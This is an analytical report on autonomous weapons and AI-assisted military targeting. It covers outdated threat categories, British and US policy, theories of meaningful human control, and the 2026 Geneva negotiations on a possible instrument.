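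A force can partly make up for this by sending a second drone to film the first, or by fitting a transmitter that sends one image just before impact, though both give the enemy a signal to detect or jam. It can also test the same software on a range with known objects, though this only shows how it performs there. Without any of these, the force learns nothing about the accuracy of its categories from each launch, and even a hundred launches can't show whether a confidence score of 0.9 is justified.

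Ukraine's newer interceptor drones avoid the problem by keeping a person for one step. The defence ministry says an operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, and the software then does most of the steering and the interception. The operator can compare the result with the order.

### Britain's plans

Britain is moving towards more automation but has not settled how much. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because adversaries would not accept the same limits. in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays the interview, reports that he saw no conflict with the policy and that some British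 missile systems already find and engage targets with limited human intervention. Semafor reports that defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that people always choose targets. According to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, Luke Pollard, a defence minister in the government that has since taken office, has repeated the older wording about human involvement.

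Britain is funding both decision support and autonomy. In January the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies for a four-year contract under Asgard, a targeting programme with more than £1 billion in funding (Computer Weekly, *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*). Asgard is meant to help fulfil a government promise to make the armed forces ten times as lethal within ten years. War on the Rocks puts planned spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030. In August Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train its own systems on Ukrainian battlefield data.

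Those data should help with Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields. The three videos that Alblas and colleagues used suggest how much results can vary even within that war. A British force elsewhere would meet different vehicles, different weather and a different share of civilians, so it would need its own checks.

The Ministry of Defence's record on civilian harm makes it doubtful that an automated pipeline would have the records of wrong strikes it needs to correct its categories. In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) discusses the ministry's plans for a tenfold increase in lethality alongside what he calls its failure to record such harm. If that increase meant 1,000 strikes instead of 100, and one strike in 20 hit the wrong target, the number of wrong strikes would rise from five to 50. Keeping it at five would require an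 error rate of one in 200. A ministry that counts destroyed targets but not harmed civilians could show that it had met the lethality goal, but could not tell whether its error rate was one in 20 or one in 200.

### Open ocean and city streets

Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter to confuse a sensor, but not in close combat on the ground, where the enemy hides among civilians.

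Past cases fit his claim only partly, since the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns both happened in the sky. Besides clutter, the base rate matters, and so does whether anyone would report a mistake. A rough comparison of settings separates these conditions:

| Setting | Can sensors tell threats apart? | Harmless objects nearby | Who would notice a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile salvo at high altitude | Usually | Few | The defenders' own radars |
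| Busy airspace | Often, with dangerous exceptions | Many | Air forces and airlines, within hours |
| Open ocean | Large warships yes, small boats poorly | Varies by route | Shipowners for large vessels, perhaps nobody for a fishing boat |
| Front line without civilians | Vehicles often, people poorly | Few | The attacker, if it hits its own side |
| Inhabited town | Poorly | Many | Neighbours, whom the attacker may never hear |

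High altitude does well on every criterion, as Ramos expects. Ukraine's interceptors benefit from similar conditions, since few harmless objects fly like an attack drone. The ocean is a more doubtful case than he suggests. A small boat that sinks at night leaves no crater to photograph and may leave no witnesses, so a weapon could misclassify fishing boats for a long time before anyone found out. Automated targeting of vehicles may work better than Ramos allows on a front line that civilians have left, provided the software can handle conditions like those in the second Ukrainian video.

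His argument is strongest for towns. He describes a child crouched by a roadside who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and says that what is missing is judgement rather than data. Data are also a large part of the problem, because calibrating software on such scenes would require thousands of examples labelled with the child's real purpose, which is often impossible to establish after an attack. Soldiers have no better record to learn from, but an unsure soldier can get new evidence by shouting, moving to a better position or waiting a minute to see what the child does. A weapon could do some of this if it were designed to and had enough battery life.

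## What does meaningful human control require, and who disagrees?

Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" is one of several official phrases for something most governments say they want but few define. The best known is "meaningful human control". Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, traces it to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. In 2013 Moyes urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, and he wanted efforts to prohibit fully autonomous ones to centre on a robust definition of "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

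The word "meaningful" excludes a person who presses the release button without understanding the weapon or the situation. "Individual attacks" places the control just before a weapon fires, the stage at which the operator usually acts. Article 36 said little more about what such control would look like, and Wood thinks some later versions of the idea are still vague.

### Reasons and responsibility

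In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory of the phrase, and they proposed one. On their account, people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
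- **Tracing.** At least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for what it does.

The theory builds on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's older idea about free will, that a person controls an act if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A weapon could therefore be under meaningful control while it flies without an operator, and having a person at the button might not be enough.

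Suppose a missile hits the trade school because a file still describes it as a workshop. Tracking fails, because the planners want to destroy military sites and spare pupils, but the targeting system did not respond when the building became a school. Tracing may succeed, because the officer who approved the launch may have fully understood the missile and accepted responsibility for using it. A force could satisfy the tracing condition for years while its threat categories went out of date. In Minab even tracing is doubtful, since some staff misunderstood what their software checked.

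Tracking is therefore the part of the theory that bears on keeping categories accurate. Its weakness is that it sets no standard of success. No person or machine responds to every relevant fact, so someone still has to set an acceptable error rate for labels and measure the actual rate.

### The American standard

The United States avoids the word "control". Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop for every use of force. According to Wood, its requirements include systems that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on system status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Status feedback can show an operator that the weapon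 is working, but not whether the target it hit was military.

The word "appropriate" lets one policy cover a missile salvo at sea and a search for fighters in a town, which need different kinds of supervision. It also makes violations hard to prove, because the force using a weapon largely decides what supervision is appropriate.

President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released one by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing definitions because people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

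In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine but did not publish it, so the public can read only the 2018 edition. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the new one, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It describes current systems as ones in which a person initiates actions, and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI but does not supply them.

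The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, which describes a possible future rather than current practice, but the reply does not specify which decisions count as critical. Hegseth has since announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to speed up purchases of new technology (C4ISRNET, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026).

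In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed over who sets the limits. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose and blacklisted the company. By 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a C4ISRNET headline.

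A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the use of AI that later drew the most attention. According to IANS, The Washington Post reported that the military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If so, the chatbot was supporting decisions that people formally made, and Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons did not apply.

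### Must a person approve each attack?

Read literally, Moyes's phrase requires a person to control every attack. Governments often appeal to a similar idea when critics challenge them. For example, Israel's military says that authorised officers approve its targets, according to Outlook India.

The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Those rules might still allow a weapon to attack a warship without anyone approving that particular attack.

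The best argument for requiring a person to approve each attack is that circumstances can change between activating a weapon and the strike. A person who activates a weapon with a general target profile may not know which object it will strike, or when and where. Before it strikes, a family may drive into the area or a soldier may surrender. Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be called off once the target is plainly civilian, but this does little to protect civilians if nobody is watching the target.

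The law of war places duties on states and people, and ThePrint reports that some states see gaps in accountability when a machine selects the target. The coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in a March speech to UN delegates, *Statement on Box V* (2026), that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful control, which depends partly on users understanding how the system works.

Requiring an officer's approval can also slow an attack, though not by much if each review takes 20 seconds, as reviews of the names Lavender produced reportedly did. To preserve this limit on pace, a rule would have to specify the evidence the officer must see or a minimum review time.

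Opponents can point out that people approved the strikes on the Belgrade embassy and the Minab school, and that reviewers in experiments accept a good deal of wrong advice. Those cases show that human approval isn't enough, but it can still help, since an attentive reviewer with independent evidence removes some errors.

Requiring an officer to approve each attack does less to keep the threat category accurate, because an officer who refuses to strike the trade school doesn't change its database record. To correct the category, the staff who maintain the record need to know about the refusal and the reason for it. The rule could also require officers to report refusals to those staff, but approval alone doesn't ensure this.

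### Control over the advice

Lawyers and philosophers who worry about automation bias want to extend the demand for meaningful human control to decision-support systems. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) mainly argues that a person who can formally accept or reject a machine's advice may still lack meaningful control because they have too little time. Either the situation itself or commanders can cause this shortage.

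Their example of the first is nuclear early warning. A missile usually lands less than 30 minutes after launch, and supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even very accurate software makes rare mistakes, including some no person would make, and that its reasons are hard to inspect. With nuclear weapons at stake, officials would have to verify every alarm. If software raises the alarm four minutes earlier but officials need six extra minutes to check it, the leader has two minutes less than before. However, the chapter has no measurements of the time gained or the extra time spent checking, and alarms from older systems need checking too, so the argument makes the gain uncertain but doesn't rule it out.

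Their example of the second is Gaza. According to sources in the Israeli army's targeting division, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, about 730 times as many. The sources said their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues think this pressure combines with people's ordinary tendencies to focus on what is in front of them, here a list of names, and to keep their later judgements close to the first answer they see.

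They also cite an asymmetry in blame. An officer who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, whereas an officer who follows bad advice can blame the software. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. An officer who wants to avoid blame will reject a target only if

chance that the target is wrong > blame for a wrong rejection ÷ (blame for a wrong rejection + blame for a wrong approval)

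If a wrong rejection brings four times as much blame as a wrong approval, the officer will reject a target only when at least 80% sure that it is wrong. If the army reverses the ratio, the officer will reject a target when at least 20% sure. A commander can therefore affect how many errors reviewers catch by changing how blame is assigned, without changing the software or retraining anyone.

Amoroso and colleagues' legal argument is less convincing. They reason that if Lavender is wrong in about 10% of cases, Israel accepts the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it is not allowed to attack, which violates the rules on distinction and proportionality. But every method of targeting produces errors, and even at an error rate of 1%, an army that attacks 1,000 targets is virtually certain to hit at least one wrong one. The legal judgment therefore has to depend on the size of the error rate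 and the checks that the army skipped. Their complaint about precautions, that officers had no time to look into a target, is stronger, though it depends on anonymous accounts that the Israeli military disputes.

The chapter recommends designing systems around the people who use them, distributing responsibility clearly within the command, and training people to resist automation bias. It also recommends that states write these measures into a treaty or, failing that, into their own doctrine and manuals. The measures apply earlier than the demand for approval, because they cover the staff who handle a label long before anyone launches a weapon. A state could also extend clear responsibility to the office that keeps the facilities database. Better training and screens would help officers judge the nominations they receive, but would not update old records.

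### Control at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks the last moment before an attack is the wrong place to look for control. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Any white van might carry explosives or groceries, and soldiers have to judge from its movements, the time of day and how far it departs from local habits. Santoro's argument runs as follows:

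1. If such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle put them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.
2. If a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a tired person with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better.
3. Every method trades missed threats against harm to civilians. Leaders should settle that trade in advance, in line with the law and the rules of engagement, because individual soldiers will settle it inconsistently.
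4. Operators should then watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong, instead of second-guessing single decisions under fire.

The first two steps depend on Santoro's stated condition that the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". This was true of the bomber crew over Belgrade, but soldiers at a checkpoint can stop the van, question the driver or ask a shopkeeper whose it is. A cue that engineers could include in principle may also never have been recorded.

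The third step is difficult because the share of mistakes changes with the base rate. Settings that produce one mistake in three on an ordinary day would produce about two in three on a market day with four times as many harmless vans. Software could count the vans and adjust, but only if its designers had thought of it. Otherwise, somebody in the field has to notice the market.

Santoro's monitors should look for such a change, which makes his position the most promising of the four for correcting categories. It gives people the job of comparing many decisions, which an officer who approves one target at a time cannot do. However, his monitors look for drifting patterns and odd outputs, and he proposes no check of who was in the vans. On market day they would see more vans flagged, but to tell whether the extra ones were hostile, they would also need independent findings from a sample of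 attacks.

Santoro proposes extending to engineers the distinctions that military justice draws between mistake, negligence and intent. An engineer who followed procedures in good faith would be held less responsible than one who ignored a known fault. The principle is sensible, but the histories of Aegis and of the John S. McCain's navigation system suggest that institutions seldom apply it to designers. Santoro regards his approach as compatible with Directive 3000.09, which does not specify at what stage people must exercise judgment.

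### Limits set before launch

Wood's article goes further than Santoro's in one respect, by defending weapons that nobody can stop or redirect after launch. He argues that some versions of meaningful human control are "bans in disguise". If a version requires control or oversight during the attack, a weapon that works without either fails by definition, however well it is designed. He accepts that control is necessary and objects only to requiring people to exercise it while the weapon is operating.

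Wood instead proposes limits that people set beforehand, such as where and when the weapon may operate and what it may attack, with a specific human decision behind each launch. He calls a weapon used this way "will-extending" because it carries out what a person has decided, and contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, which take over the decision.

These limits reduce risk in a way that one can calculate. Suppose harmless trucks that match a weapon's target profile turn up at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. The number that the weapon can expect to meet is that rate multiplied by the area and the time:

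- A weapon that searches 25 square kilometres for two hours can expect to meet one.
- A weapon that searches five square kilometres for half an hour can expect to meet 0.05, which means about a 5% chance of meeting any.

The second figure depends on the commander's estimate of the traffic. If refugees start to use the road and the rate rises tenfold, the chance of meeting a harmless truck goes from 5% to about 39%, though the limits have not changed.

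Wood's main illustration is a thermostat that adjusts an office to its owner's comfort. A colleague with a medical condition visits on a day when the owner is wearing a thick sweater, and the thermostat cools the room. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, the thermostat fails to track the owner's moral reason for keeping the room warm. Wood thinks the owner still controls the thermostat, even if the settings can be changed only in the morning, and is at fault for forgetting the colleague.

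Wood's account of control seems right about blame, but identifying who must answer for the result does not prevent the harm or remind that person of something they forgot. The commander who sets the target profile may never have known the relevant fact, and limits on the weapon's use do not supply it. Wood also assumes that states try in good faith to obey the law, so his argument offers little reassurance about those that don't.

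Short time limits can still help keep categories accurate, though Wood defends them for other reasons. If a weapon expires after half an hour, someone has to decide again before the next launch and can use whatever the force has learned since, whereas a weapon that waits for a month gives no such opportunity. The limit helps only if the crew makes a real decision each time instead of copying yesterday's settings.

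### The Geneva text of September 2026

Diplomats have argued over these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states normally decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Between 2024 and 2026, an expert group chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch held 30 days of formal meetings on the elements of a possible agreement about lethal autonomous weapons.

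By then, the official language had changed from "meaningful" human control to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states had come to see the older term as too political. The programme of meetings published by UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, includes a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts put much of its work into defining autonomous weapons. Its *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, still counts a weapon that selects its own targets as autonomous if a person has set the parameters for them. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put on record on the last day of the talks that the final wording should be read as depending on what a weapon can do, not on its intended purpose. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that soldiers have picked out,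 such as a particular formation, from a category within which the weapon chooses for itself.

The distinction matches the difference between a label on an object and a threat category. A crew that picks out a particular column of tanks has looked at those tanks. If the crew instead enters "tanks", the weapon applies that category to whatever it meets. Apparently only the second arrangement falls under the definition, but the first still depends on the crew recognising the column correctly.

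The group adopted its report on the night of 4 to 5 September. A week later, In den Bosch presented it and listed its main contents, according to a transcript in the documents of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States agreed on the definition, the need for human control and judgment to comply with the law of war, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. The text is not binding. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase. It also read the text as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, which is close to Wood's view.

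### Did the United States and Russia weaken it?

The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the final day revising the document, and that their two delegations removed several safeguards. IANS, which relays the report, lists three:

- a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a provision on ethical considerations
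- a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack

The Post relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it had seen. The American State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to the newspaper. Its account is the main evidence for the deletion of the human-review provision, but other evidence supports the general claim. Austria's delegate complained at the September meeting that "a few delegations" had brought in deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, without naming them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026) reports that Washington sought flexibility on human judgment. The head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous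 weapons* (2026).

The importance of that deletion depends on what the provision covered, which is unclear from the press accounts. If it applied to every target that an autonomous weapon finds in flight, it would have required a person in the loop each time and made such weapons pointless, which would explain why states that want them objected. If it applied to target lists that AI prepares in advance, it would have been a step towards the control over decision support that Amoroso and colleagues want.

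Two other cuts may have mattered more for threat categories. Human Rights Watch found that the final report no longer mentions the design and development of autonomous weapons, or explainability and traceability. Santoro would place most human control in design and development. Traceability lets an investigator find the image, rule or record that led to a wrong strike. Without it, a force may know that it hit a school but not what to correct.

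The Red Cross had asked for more than the draft contained. In a working paper, ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. Other objects, such as a school with troops inside, become military objectives through their use, which can end within hours. A tank seldom becomes a civilian object. The proposal would therefore limit autonomous weapons to the categories that go out of date most slowly, which is a good reason for it even apart from the ethics of machines killing people. It would not address errors in a target list like the one that included the Minab school, because people approved that strike.

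### The review conference of November 2026

The member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for a review conference, held every five years. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). About 100 states also wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Greek site InfoCom (2026). The Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026) reports that Ukraine, which is developing such weapons, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

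Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war. It accepted that people must control them, but wanted each state to decide how. Diplomats told reporters that Russia's objections over procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions at the conference.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that early on Saturday 21 November, the delegates gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, though the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted for negotiating an instrument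 in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

The new mandate commits states to working on an instrument, while the previous one only covered formulating possible elements of one. But the states that opposed binding rules in November can block them again in 2028, so some observers and former military officials suggest a separate process outside the convention. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines took that route in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, but the United States, Russia and Israel have never joined it.
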